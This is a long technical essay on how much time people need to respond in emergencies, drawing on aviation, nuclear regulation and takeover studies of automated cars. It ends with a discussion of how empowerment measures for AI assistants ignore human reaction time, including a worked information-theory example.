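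The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined Boeing's assumptions after the second crash. In line with FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement and act on it immediately. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. But it didn't simulate the faulty sensor, which in the real flights also set off a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots therefore faced one clear symptom, while the airline crews had to work out which of several alarms mattered most.

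On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS first pushed the nose down for 9 seconds. The captain began to reverse this with the switches about 3 seconds after it stopped, or 12 seconds after it started. He was probably already pulling on the control column, so he was slow to choose the right remedy but not necessarily slow to react.

The Indonesian flight shows a different weakness in the assumption, which is that a single reaction time does not measure how often a person can repeat the response while also trying to find the cause. MCAS could start again 5 seconds after the pilot let go of the switches, and it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it every time until the last few activations, which they only partly corrected.

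On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They cut power to the stabilizer's motor, restored it, saw the problem return, cut the power again and flew on to their destination. A crew could therefore find the right action, but the design relied on every crew finding it. The NTSB made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers consider all the alarms a fault can cause and that the FAA develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

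After the first crash, the FAA made another estimate of pilots' responses, assuming that 99 out of 100 crews would react successfully within 10 seconds. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, revealed this assumption at a hearing. The FAA projected 15 more crashes over the model's service life if the problem went uncorrected, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software.

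### A return to the airport that expired

In January 2009, geese flew into both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 soon after it took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. The Airbus A320 lost almost all its thrust below 3,000 feet (900 metres), and Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

Investigators used simulators to find out whether the pilot could have returned to the airport. CBS News reported that pilots at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse repeatedly landed back at LaGuardia, but only by turning at once, with almost no time to assess the situation. FunFactz, a popular facts website, says the NTSB ran thirteen attempts to return to LaGuardia, and that some of those with an immediate turn succeeded. When the simulator pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow realistic time for a decision, the aircraft crashed short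 of the runway.

That one failed attempt shows that 35 seconds was too long, but not what the longest workable delay was. A later calculation of possible glide paths put that limit at about 16 seconds after the bird strike. The 35-second allowance is not especially pessimistic, because the crew set the thrust levers to idle, the second step of their checklist for a double engine failure, about 50 seconds after the strike, according to the NTSB's accident report.

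Sullenberger also had no way of knowing whether a return would work. He told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because an aircraft that fell short of the runway would have had nowhere else to land. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) quotes Airbus as saying that the return was "technically feasible" but that the river landing seemed the most appropriate decision. A pilot who knew the outcome in advance could have returned, but this was no longer possible by the time a real crew had understood the problem.

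The checklist also assumed more time than the crew had. Airbus had written it for engine failures above 20,000 feet. At the checklist's typical descent rate of 1,600 feet per minute, a crew at that height would have more than 12 minutes. One part calls for several 30-second waits between attempts to restart the engines. Flight 1549's crew got partway through the first of three parts and never reached the instructions for landing on water. The airline's simulator training had not prepared them for this either, because it began at 25,000 feet and always ended with at least one engine running again.

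### Thirty minutes in a nuclear control room

Nuclear regulators take the opposite approach from the one behind the 737 MAX and assume, for design purposes, that operators do nothing useful at first. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation states in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that if a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes, an automatic system should provide it, and the plant should need no human action during that time. A cooling system, for example, should start by itself with enough water to last until the operators are ready to act.

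The 30 minutes gives operators time to find out what has gone wrong in a complicated plant, choose a procedure and carry it out, not just to press a button. Operators may act sooner, and the design should let them start safety systems by hand but not cancel a correct automatic action. Even when an action comes after the 30 minutes, the organization running the plant must show, from an analysis of the task, that people will have enough time and are reliable enough before relying on it.

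The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, to which Germany belongs, uses the same limit. It allows exceptions if the plant's owner can justify them and staff regularly practise the action in a full simulator. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

The rules also differ in when the clock starts. The European association counts from the event that starts the accident, whereas ONR counts from when the operators become aware that they need to act. If an alarm took 5 minutes to sound, ONR's rule would require the automatic systems to cope for 35 minutes after the event. Timing a driver from the appearance of an obstacle differs from timing from the warning tone in the same way.

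American regulators began with reactors that already depended on prompt human action. *Item B-17*, an issue the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified in 1978, concerned how soon operators should have to act and when automation should replace them. At some plants, operators had to switch the emergency cooling by hand from one water source to another after a pipe break, and the size of the break determined how much time they had.

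An American standard, ANS-58.8, introduced simple timing tests in 1984. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, designers used them to decide whether operators could start a safety system or whether it had to start automatically, and the times included a generous margin. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) says that a later edition allows credit for an action in the safety analysis only if the action meets the time requirements. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also includes methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time each manual action needs.

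### Failure probability at each time

A fixed limit treats an action as either available or not. Nuclear engineers also use time-reliability curves, which give the probability that a crew will fail to respond within any given time. The human cognitive reliability model, which G. W. Hannaman and colleagues developed from simulator data in 1984, is one of the best known. For practised actions that take little thought, its curve is

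P = exp(−[(*t*/*T* − 0.7) / 0.407]^1.2)

P is the probability that the crew has not responded, *t* the time available and *T* the median response time. The formula applies when *t* is more than 0.7 times *T*. It gives these values:

| Time available, as a multiple of the median | Probability of no response in time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 11% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 2.5 | 0.26% |
| 3 | 0.03% |

Hannaman's worked example concerns a pressurised water reactor that should have shut down automatically but hasn't. The crew has to notice this and insert the control rods by hand. The median time is 25 seconds, 10 to detect the failure and 15 to act. The model adjusts this median for experience, stress and the quality of the controls. Because this crew is well trained and its controls are good, only stress changes the median, multiplying it by 1.28 to give 32 seconds.

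The crew has 79 seconds before the pressure becomes too high. That is 2.47 times the median, so

P = exp(−[(2.47 − 0.7) / 0.407]^1.2) = 0.0029

The crew would fail to respond in time in about one case in 340. If, for illustration, the automatic shutdown failed once in 100,000 demands, both would fail in about three of every 100 million demands.

This low figure depends heavily on the inputs. If the median were 40 seconds instead of 32, the failure probability would rise to 2.0%, nearly seven times as high. The type of thinking matters even more. With the original 32-second median and the same 79 seconds, the model's curve for actions that follow a rule or procedure gives a failure probability of 6%, and its curve for situations the crew has to work out for itself gives 13%. An analyst who treats an unfamiliar emergency as routine could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of more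 than 40.

The model also covers only failures to respond in time, so an analyst has to separately estimate errors by crews who respond promptly but misunderstand the problem or break a rule. It uses the same curve for people who never notice a signal and people who notice it but act slowly, although nothing suggests that the two groups should follow the same pattern.

### A fixed cut-off or a probability curve

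With a 30-minute cut-off, the designer has to assume that action by the reactor crew with 79 seconds fails, and provide another automatic safeguard. But the curve predicts that the crew's action will succeed 99.7% of the time.

British regulators use both methods, for different purposes. ONR applies the 30-minute rule when checking whether a plant's design can withstand the faults it should. For estimates of overall risk, it asks for the most realistic timing available, because assuming that operators never act in the first half hour would distort comparisons between accidents.

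A cut-off is useful when the slowest response times are unknown, because designers need to know only that practically everyone will be ready by then. It also prevents anyone from using an optimistic median response time to justify a weak safeguard. However, it gives no credit for some useful actions and creates an arbitrary step. With a 30-minute cut-off, an action needed at 29 minutes gets no credit, while one needed at 31 minutes may get nearly full credit. A curve avoids this step and shows how much safer each extra second would make the design, which helps designers choose between improving the alarm and making the fault develop more slowly.

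The weakness of a curve is that safety depends on the slowest responses, for which there are few data. If the drivers given 7 seconds' warning in the blocked-lane experiment followed a lognormal curve, only about one in 800 would first steer more than 10 seconds after the request. Yet in the Iowa studies of routine handovers, drivers sometimes failed to take over when given 10 seconds. The curve describes volunteers who were awake and facing an obvious emergency, but the worst delays come from people in other conditions. The FAA's assumption that 99 crews in 100 would cope with MCAS within 10 seconds was similarly flawed, because it gave a precise probability without evidence of how crews would respond to all the alarms at once.

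A fixed time isn't cautious just because it is fixed. What matters is which side of it earns credit:

| Rule | Time | Human action that the design relies on | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules for automated lane keeping | At least 10 s after the request | None, except perhaps after a severe failure | The car stops itself |
| 737 MAX certification | 4 s after the malfunction | The correct response within that time | The malfunction continues or repeats |
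| Nuclear design analysis | 30 min | None before then | Automatic systems keep the plant safe |

Lengthening the 10 seconds or the 30 minutes would require the machine to manage for longer without human action. If the 4 seconds had been longer, Boeing would have had to show that the aircraft could survive a larger movement of the stabilizer, which is why choosing too short a time was so dangerous.

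The nuclear approach would be hard for Level 2 cars to meet, because they rely on drivers to step in at once. Suppose a regulator gave drivers no credit until 99% of surprised but attentive people would have started to brake, which is 3.3 seconds in Koppa's distribution. At 120 km/h, with braking at 5.7 m/s², a driver would get credit for stopping only if the hazard was visible at least 6.2 seconds before the car would reach it. In at least 50 of the 109 Autopilot crashes for which NHTSA estimated this time, it was less than 5 seconds. If those cars had been travelling at 120 km/h, all of them would have needed an automatic safeguard under this rule.

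## Predicting whether a particular person can act in time

A fixed time limit gives quick and slow drivers the same amount of time to take over. If a car could predict how long its driver needs, it could warn a slow driver earlier, or start braking by itself when that driver would not be ready. Some researchers base such predictions on a theory of how people decide to act. Others train a computer model on recordings of drivers to detect signs of a slow response.

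### Evidence that adds up to a decision

*Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and Engström, 2019) reviews takeover experiments and searches existing driving models for ones that could simulate a takeover. It notes that simulations help designers only if the models are accurate. Accurate models might also show whether people drive roughly after a takeover because automation has impaired their control, or only because they started late and had to hurry.

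Markkula and colleagues' crash recordings suggested that the brain collects noisy evidence of a threat until there is enough to trigger braking. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, review 28 publications that turn this idea into mathematics. The basic equation is

dD = *v* dt + σ dW

D is the evidence collected so far, and dD is its change during a very short time dt. The drift *v* is the average rate at which evidence arrives. dW is a random step, as likely to be negative as positive, and σ sets the strength of this noise. In each hundredth of a second, D rises by *v*/100, plus or minus a random amount of about σ/10. The driver begins to brake when D reaches a boundary *a*. The model then adds a "non-decision time" for seeing the threat and moving the foot.

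If evidence arrives at a steady average rate, the mean decision time is *a*/*v* and its standard deviation is σ√*a*/*v*^1.5. The following times, which leave out the non-decision time, assume for illustration that *a* is 1 and σ is 0.5:

| Evidence per second (*v*) | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 s | 1.6 s | 4.8 s |
| 1 | 1.0 s | 0.9 s | 2.0 s |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |

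The times are skewed because noise can shorten a decision by at most the whole decision time, but can keep the total evidence below the boundary for several times the average. Urgent scenes supply evidence faster, which shortens all the times, especially the slowest. Doubling *v* halves the mean and cuts the 95th percentile by more than half.

On a real road, the evidence grows as the car gets closer. For an obstacle that is *T* seconds away at first, the growth rate of the image is 1/(*T* − *t*) after *t* seconds. If the drift is *k* times this rate, the evidence without noise adds up to *k* ln[*T*/(*T* − *t*)]. It reaches the boundary at

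*t* = *T*(1 − e^(−*a*/*k*))

The driver therefore responds after a fixed fraction of the time available. This closely matches the blocked-lane experiment, in which drivers took 42% of a 5-second time budget and 41% of a 7-second one. The match may be a coincidence, because those drivers had been looking at a screen and had to look up before they could see the obstacle. The pattern also fails in an experiment by Huang and Pitts, included in Liang and colleagues' 2026 review, in which drivers took 1.75 seconds with a 4-second budget and 1.79 seconds with a 7-second one.

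### How well accumulation models fit drivers

The growing image of the vehicle ahead does not fully explain when drivers brake. According to Bontje and colleagues, Markkula's 2014 version of the model reproduced how people brake behind a slowing vehicle but predicted braking too early behind a stationary one. In a later comparison by Xue and colleagues, accumulation models fitted braking times better than models in which the driver brakes as soon as the image grows fast enough, but an ordinary statistical regression fitted them best.

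One advantage of accumulation models is that their terms represent things that can differ between drivers. Holding a tablet, for example, should lengthen the non-decision time, and glancing away from the road should weaken the evidence. Svärd and colleagues used recordings of real crashes and near-crashes to test the effect of glances. Their model fitted better when they assumed that drivers looking away still collected evidence, but more slowly. In a study of pedestrians deciding when to cross, a mental task weakened their response to the evidence, and brain activity measurements supported this explanation.

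A model with two boundaries, one for braking and one for steering, can also predict which action a driver chooses. In one study, the model matched the timing of drivers' steering after the vehicle ahead braked, but not after another vehicle cut in. Predicting that someone will act within two seconds is of limited use without also predicting whether they will brake or steer.

Most of the studies that estimated a model's parameters pooled data from all participants. A model fitted this way describes how response times spread across a group, but not where a particular driver falls in that spread. Bontje and colleagues also left out studies of takeovers from automation, so the good fits in their review are mostly for people who were already driving or walking. Of the 28 publications, 23 share at least one author with the review, so independent tests are still scarce.

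The recordings of ordinary owners have the same limitation. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* compares the automation's approach with a model of how people brake, but that model describes the whole sample and does not show what each driver expected. Other car-following formulas improved takeover predictions by about as much, so the result is not strong evidence that drivers were responding specifically to the growing image.

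### Predictions from eyes, posture and heartbeat

Machine-learning programs find patterns that link a driver's state before the request to what happened afterwards, without a theory of how drivers decide. In *Safe Control Transitions*, Greer, Deo and colleagues (2023) used cameras to predict takeover time and a readiness score for the driver, and they report that the predictions hold up across several camera views. An earlier model by Rangesh and colleagues based its predictions on how long drivers had kept their eyes on the road, their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedals.

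Other researchers measure the body's internal state. The AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) describes an experiment with 32 people, aged 26 on average, who played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car. The researchers recorded their glances, pupils, heart rate and skin conductance, an electrical measure that changes with sweating. The best model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It worked best with data from the last 11 seconds before the takeover. Skin conductance was the most useful signal, followed by heart rate.

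The AAA Foundation's summary gives no accuracy figure and no result for drivers the model had not seen before. It says that models that learn an individual's patterns have great potential to improve accuracy. If so, a car may need to observe a new owner for some time before its predictions are most accurate, and because takeovers are rare, it would have few to learn from.

*EEG-based Prediction of Driver Takeover Performance* used brain signals from 72 people, who each took over eight times, to predict how well they did it. Researchers rated the takeovers from video as high, medium or low quality, and the best model put 84.2% in the right category. That is a good score, but with 480 candidate features and at most 576 takeovers to learn from, the model could easily have picked up patterns peculiar to these people. The method also requires drivers to wear electrodes on their heads, which few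 would do.

A model with high overall accuracy can also miss the slowest takeovers, which are the ones that matter most. Pakdamanian and colleagues' model classified takeover times as under 3 seconds, 3 to 7 seconds or over 7 seconds, with 93% accuracy. If only 5 takeovers in 100 lasted more than 7 seconds, a model could miss all five and still be 95% accurate.

### The Delft prediction study

In *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how many seconds a driver would take to resume control. They used data from the Delft simulator experiment, in which 57 drivers each took over nine times, in three traffic densities and after memory tasks of three difficulty levels. They analysed 479 of the 513 takeovers.

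One input was "perceived spare capacity", which is how capable drivers felt minus how demanding they found the takeover. Drivers rated both on five-point scales. The other inputs were 13 personal characteristics, such as age, annual mileage, trust in automation and attitude to risk. The researchers used no eye or body measurements.

| Inputs | Average error | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
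| 13 characteristics | 1.00 s | 1% |
| Spare capacity | 0.94 s | 13% |
| Both | 0.94 s | 14% |

The best model was only slightly better than guessing the average every time. Its root-mean-square error was 1.21 seconds, compared with about 1.31 seconds for guessing the average, a figure inferred from the share of variation the model explained.

Liang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that spare capacity alone gives reliable predictions. They rely partly on a correlation of −0.98 between spare capacity and takeover time, but they calculated it from the average takeover time at each level of spare capacity, which removes most of the differences between people. A car has to predict individual takeovers, and for those the correlation between predicted and actual times was only 0.40.

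Drivers also gave the ratings after each takeover, which is too late to be useful in a car. One of the statements they rated was "I responded to the takeover request promptly", so the model partly predicted takeover time from drivers' own opinions of how quickly they had responded. The researchers suggest replacing the questionnaire with live measurements such as eye movements or heart rate, but they have not yet shown that these track spare capacity.

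This study doesn't show whether the predictions hold for new drivers either. The researchers split the takeovers at random for training and testing, so the model would nearly always have trained on other takeovers by the drivers it was tested on. A fair test would keep all nine takeovers by some drivers out of the training data. The personal characteristics predicted poorly even with this advantage, which is fairly strong evidence that a questionnaire about a person's age and driving habits is little help in predicting how fast they will take over.

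### Adding a buffer to the prediction

An adaptive time budget uses the prediction to decide when to issue the takeover request. Liang and colleagues define it in their 2026 review as

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer has to cover the manoeuvre and any error in the prediction, and should also spare the driver unnecessary stress. To find a typical buffer size, the reviewers collected experiments whose recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Among the ten that also reported takeover times, the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the mean buffer was 6.00 seconds. These add up to a time budget of 8.65 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 288 metres.

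The 6-second average is a weak basis for a design. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended budget was the longest or the only one the researchers had tested, so the average partly reflects what they chose to test. One experiment recommended 15 seconds, including a buffer of almost 12. Without that experiment, the mean falls to 5.3 seconds.

Li and colleagues (2021) compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. According to the Liang and colleagues review, 4 seconds was the smallest buffer that met a preset collision rate. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, from the same Delft group, instead reports that every takeover succeeded and that drivers liked 4 seconds most. Because the two accounts differ on whether 4 seconds was a safety minimum or a preference, the figure needs confirmation before anyone uses it as a limit.

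The Delft group's framework, published in November 2025, proposes that the car add a buffer of 6.35 seconds when the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds when it is longer. The researchers derived these buffers from the drivers' answers about how much warning they would have liked.

The rule can give a slower driver less time to take over. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds gets a time budget of 9.25 seconds, while one predicted to take 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. The paper also fits a straight line to the preferred budgets (0.86 times the takeover time plus 6.14 seconds), which would avoid this drop.

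The experiment also provides some evidence about how buffers affect driving. Drivers were most satisfied and felt least at risk when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over, and they braked more gently than those with less time left. But everyone had the same 7-second budget, so the drivers with 5 to 6 seconds left were those who took over within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have been better drivers or faced easier situations. Researchers would have to assign buffers at random to find out what a longer one does.

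The researchers tested the rule by comparing its budgets with those the drivers had said they preferred. Its average error was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget, and its root-mean-square error was 16% smaller. This test is easy to pass because the buffers came from the same drivers' preferences and most drivers had wanted more than 7 seconds. A fixed budget of 9 seconds might have done as well. Nobody has yet driven with the adaptive budgets, which would also be affected by errors in the car's predictions of takeover time.

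The case for adapting to traffic is stronger. With the same 7 seconds' warning, drivers in denser traffic braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. A car can also measure traffic far more easily than it can measure a driver's state of mind.

### Whether a warning can come too early

Liang and colleagues argue against giving everyone a very long time budget, even though this would avoid the need for accurate predictions. They say drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They describe an inverted U, in which results improve as the budget grows and then slowly get worse.

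The rising half of the curve has good support, but the falling half is mostly a hypothesis. The review cites Huang and Pitts on the danger of false alarms, but they tested budgets of 4 and 7 seconds, neither of which is long, and recommended 7. Wan and Wu tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and found little gain in safety beyond 10, which suggests that the curve levels off rather than falls. In a study of two-stage warnings, drivers paid more attention to their other task when the stages were 9 seconds apart than when they were 7 seconds apart, which at least hints at how harm could arise.

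Other results favour long warnings. Older drivers in one experiment preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15. On the Volvo track, drivers swerved more gently after the earlier request. In the Iowa studies of routine handovers, results were poor with 10 seconds of warning but not with 15, so performance did not decline steadily as warnings got longer.

Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, narrows the claim to a more plausible one, that early requests are most likely to seem like false alarms when the driver can't see the reason for them. A car that announces roadworks in 800 metres gives the driver a reason to get ready, but a tone alone on an empty road doesn't. Some early requests will also prove unnecessary, for instance when a blocked lane clears before the car arrives. Over months of such requests, drivers could learn to ignore the tone, and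 a simulator session with nine takeovers would not reveal this.

Liang intends adaptive time budgets for planned takeovers, such as at the end of a motorway or before bad weather. If a crash comes into view 7 seconds ahead, the car can't give the driver 9 seconds to take over. It could then use a prediction only to decide to brake by itself because the driver is unlikely to be ready.

### The slowest drivers

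If the car expects a driver to need 4 seconds to take over and the driver needs only 3, the error does no harm, because the driver just stops reading a little earlier than necessary. If the driver needs 5, the error leaves one second less for the manoeuvre. Minimising a model's average error gives both errors the same weight.

Such models also underestimate how long the slowest people take, because the best predictions stay close to the average when the inputs explain only 14% of the variation. If the predictions are right on average, a driver who takes 4 seconds longer than most will typically be predicted to take only about half a second longer.

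Suppose the average driver takes over in 2.65 seconds and a slow driver needs 6.65, but the car predicts 3.2 for them. The Delft rule then gives a budget of 8.5 seconds, half a second less than the average driver gets. The slow driver takes over with 1.85 seconds left, or about 62 metres at 120 km/h. Braking to a stop at 5.7 m/s² takes 98 metres, so only a quick lane change would avoid the obstacle.

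Only about five of the 479 takeovers belong to the slowest 1%, and more data of the same kind would be of limited help because all the Delft drivers were awake, practised and expecting another request soon. The researchers also excluded takeovers in which the driver forgot to press the button that activated manual control. This made the remaining times more accurate, but it removed a kind of failure that real cars must be designed to handle.

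Researchers would need about 3,000 takeovers, all with enough time to respond, to show with 95% confidence that a system gives too little time in fewer than one takeover in 1,000. The takeovers would have to come from a wide range of people, including tired people and those who have not had a takeover request for months.

Designers can reduce the danger by planning for the slow end of the predicted range instead of its middle. An accumulation model or a time-reliability curve provides this range, although the slow end is still an extrapolation. A safer approach is to let predictions lengthen a fixed minimum, such as the UN rules' 10 seconds, but never shorten it. The Delft rule on its own would give less than 10 seconds to anyone with a predicted takeover time below 4.7 seconds, including a slow driver wrongly predicted to be average.

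## How an assistant should count options that may expire

A car can use a prediction of takeover time to decide when to warn its driver. Some AI researchers have the broader aim of building assistants that keep people in control of what happens around them, whether on the road, in a computer game or in a code editor. To compare situations, such an assistant has to count the options the person would still have in each. The best-known measure, empowerment, counts what a person's actions could achieve but doesn't account for how long the person takes to act.

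### How empowerment works

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted one quantity that could guide an animal or a robot in any situation, so that nobody would have to write a new goal for each one. They noticed that many things worth having, such as money in the bank or high rank in a group of chimpanzees, bring more options with them. Their measure treats the path from an agent's actions to its later observations as a communication channel. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

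E = max I(A; S), over all p(a)

A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent's sensors show after the last action, and p(a) is the probability with which the agent picks each sequence. I(A; S) is the mutual information between the two:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a) / p(s)]

Here p(s|a) is the probability of observing *s* after the actions *a*, and p(s) is the average of that probability over all the action sequences the agent might pick. If the actions make no difference, the two probabilities are equal and every logarithm is zero. The maximum covers every way of mixing the actions because the measure concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it.

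Suppose a robot on a track of numbered squares can step left, stay put or step right, and can see which square it is on. One move can take it to three squares, so its empowerment is log₂(3), or 1.58 bits. Two moves allow nine sequences but lead to only five squares, which gives 2.32 bits. With a wall on its right, stepping right has the same result as staying put, so one move gives 1 bit. A robot that can move but can't see its square has no empowerment, because Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent can perceive.

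Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, warn that an agent has to calculate its empowerment from its model of the world, so a poor model skews the result. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. A driver who is sure that the car will avoid an obstacle by itself has little subjective empowerment, because steering seems to make no difference. The Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it may have been in this position, even though their steering worked.

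When an assistant does the calculation, the result also depends on its model of the person. In the formula, time is only a number of steps, and the agent can act on every one from the first, but a driver who is reading can't act right away.

### Assistants that try to give people more control

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants with an extra reward for increasing a person's empowerment. This is appealing because the assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants. In their first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a grid, and the assistant could push the blocks aside. They compared this assistant with one that tried to infer the person's goal from their movements.

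When the person started in the centre and any square could be the goal, the guessing assistant succeeded in 50% of trials. Sometimes it pushed a block onto the goal, and the person waited beside the block. This gave the assistant no further clues, so both stayed stuck. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time. But with a short, correct list of possible goals, the guessing assistant also succeeded every time, and the person needed an average of 2.6 steps instead of 4.8.

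Their second test is closer to a takeover because it involved real people under time pressure. Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override their inputs but was not given the flags' location. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot had the empowerment reward and 17% of the time when it did not. The empowerment copilot slowed and steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer.

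Real empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so Du and colleagues used a substitute. The program simulated 10 random flights from the current position and measured how widely their end points spread. This calculation does not include the player's reaction time.

They also tested the copilots with simulated players that had different weaknesses. One, called Laggy, repeated its previous input with a probability of 85% at each step, so a new decision took effect 5.7 steps late on average. For a player that often pressed the wrong control, the empowerment reward raised the success rate from 8.5% to 30.7%. Laggy landed 37.3% of the time with the reward and 38.4% without it. That difference is too small to mean anything, but Laggy was the only impaired player that the reward did not help. One simulated player is weak evidence, though the result is what one would expect from a measure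 that leaves out slowness.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measured "effective empowerment", the information that a person's current action carries about a later state, given how the person actually behaves. Their assistant did better than Du and colleagues' in harder versions of the block grid. In all three kitchens of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, it beat an assistant that acted at random.

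These experiments used only simulated people. The measure uses actual behaviour, so it could in principle register slowness. If someone always responded too late, their actions would carry little information about what happens next. But the simulated people would have to be slow in the way real people are.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that completes only the part of a line it can confidently predict and leaves the decisions to the programmer. In a test with 18 programmers, participants preferred it to a standard assistant, and it made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. A slow response matters little here, because the programmer can finish a half-written line of code later.

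Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead of information. For each goal *g* that a person might have, they calculate the probability V(g) that the person would reach it if they tried. With the setting they recommend, the person's power in bits is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Two goals the person can reach for certain give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits. In a small simulated grid, a robot trained to increase this measure fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way in all five training runs, without any information about where the person wanted to go.

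In this model, a "rationality" parameter sets how often the simulated person picks a worse action, and habits can also influence the choice, but the person always acts in time. A fixed error rate therefore gives an assistant a reason to offer fewer options but not to offer them sooner. A designer could fix this by making the parameter drop as a deadline approaches, since it can vary with the situation.

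Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, work from any given model of human behaviour, so that model could include a measured takeover time. One of their principles, "delay invariance", concerns goals that take a long time to reach rather than slow human reactions. It requires that discounting all such goals equally should not change which situation ranks higher.

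None of these formulas contains a takeover time. The goal-based ones have a natural place for it, but someone has to put it there.

### What the clock does to one bit

An example shows how large the error can be. In a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, included in a review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Suppose such a driver has a time budget of 7 seconds and can either change lanes or do nothing. An assistant that counts nominal options finds two, or 1 bit.

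The first step is to turn the average into probabilities. If the times follow a lognormal curve, the spread of their logarithms is

*s* = √ln(1 + (1.84/4.33)²) = 0.407

and the median is 4.33 × e^(−*s*²/2), or 3.99 seconds. On this curve, 91.7% of drivers make their first input within 7 seconds.

That figure is too high, because a driver who first turns the wheel after 6.9 seconds still hits the obstacle. If the manoeuvre takes 4 seconds, the buffer some takeover researchers have suggested, drivers have to begin within 3 seconds, and only 24.3% do.

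The last step converts these probabilities into bits. A lane change that comes too late has the same result as doing nothing:

| Driver's choice | Car changes lanes in time | Car does not |
|---|---|---|
| Change lanes | *q* | 1 − *q* |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

Information theorists call this a Z-channel, because the lines that connect choices to results in a diagram form a Z. Let *x* be the probability that the driver chooses to change lanes. The mutual information is then

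I = h(*xq*) − *x*h(*q*)

where h(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability *p*. The first term is the total uncertainty about what the car will do. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew the driver's choice. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives the maximum:

C = log₂(1 + 2^(−h(*q*)/*q*))

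| Driver must begin within | *q* | h(*q*) | h(*q*)/*q* | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 7 s | 0.917 | 0.413 | 0.450 | 0.79 bits |
| 3 s | 0.243 | 0.800 | 3.29 | 0.14 bits |

The nominal count is about seven times too high for a driver who has 3 seconds to begin. Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure, W, shows a similar drop. If the driver is certain to be able to stay in the lane and reaches one other goal with probability *q*, W is log₂(1 + *q*²), which is 0.88 bits for the 7-second limit and 0.08 bits for the 3-second limit.

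This kind of error matters most when it changes what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant can arrange one of two situations. In the first, the driver can go left or right around the obstacle but must begin within 3 seconds. In the second, the driver can go only left but has 7 seconds to begin. Counting nominal options gives log₂(3), or 1.58 bits, for the first and 1 bit for the second, so the assistant chooses the first.

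With *k* different manoeuvres that share the same chance of success, the capacity becomes log₂(1 + *k* × 2^(−h(*q*)/*q*)). The first situation has a capacity of 0.27 bits and the second 0.79, so ranking them by nominal count gives the wrong order. The driver would need eight different manoeuvres with the 3-second limit to match a single one with the 7-second limit. Eight is an underestimate, because people also take longer to choose among more alternatives.

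### Plans that need a correction halfway

A delay also limits what people can do after they begin to respond. A driver who is still responding to one event cannot react to a new one, so any plan that depends on a quick correction will fail.

The original definition of empowerment assumes open-loop control, in which the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and can't correct it later. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a closed-loop version, in which each action may depend on everything that has happened up to that moment. People fall between the two, because they can respond only to events that happened at least one reaction time ago.

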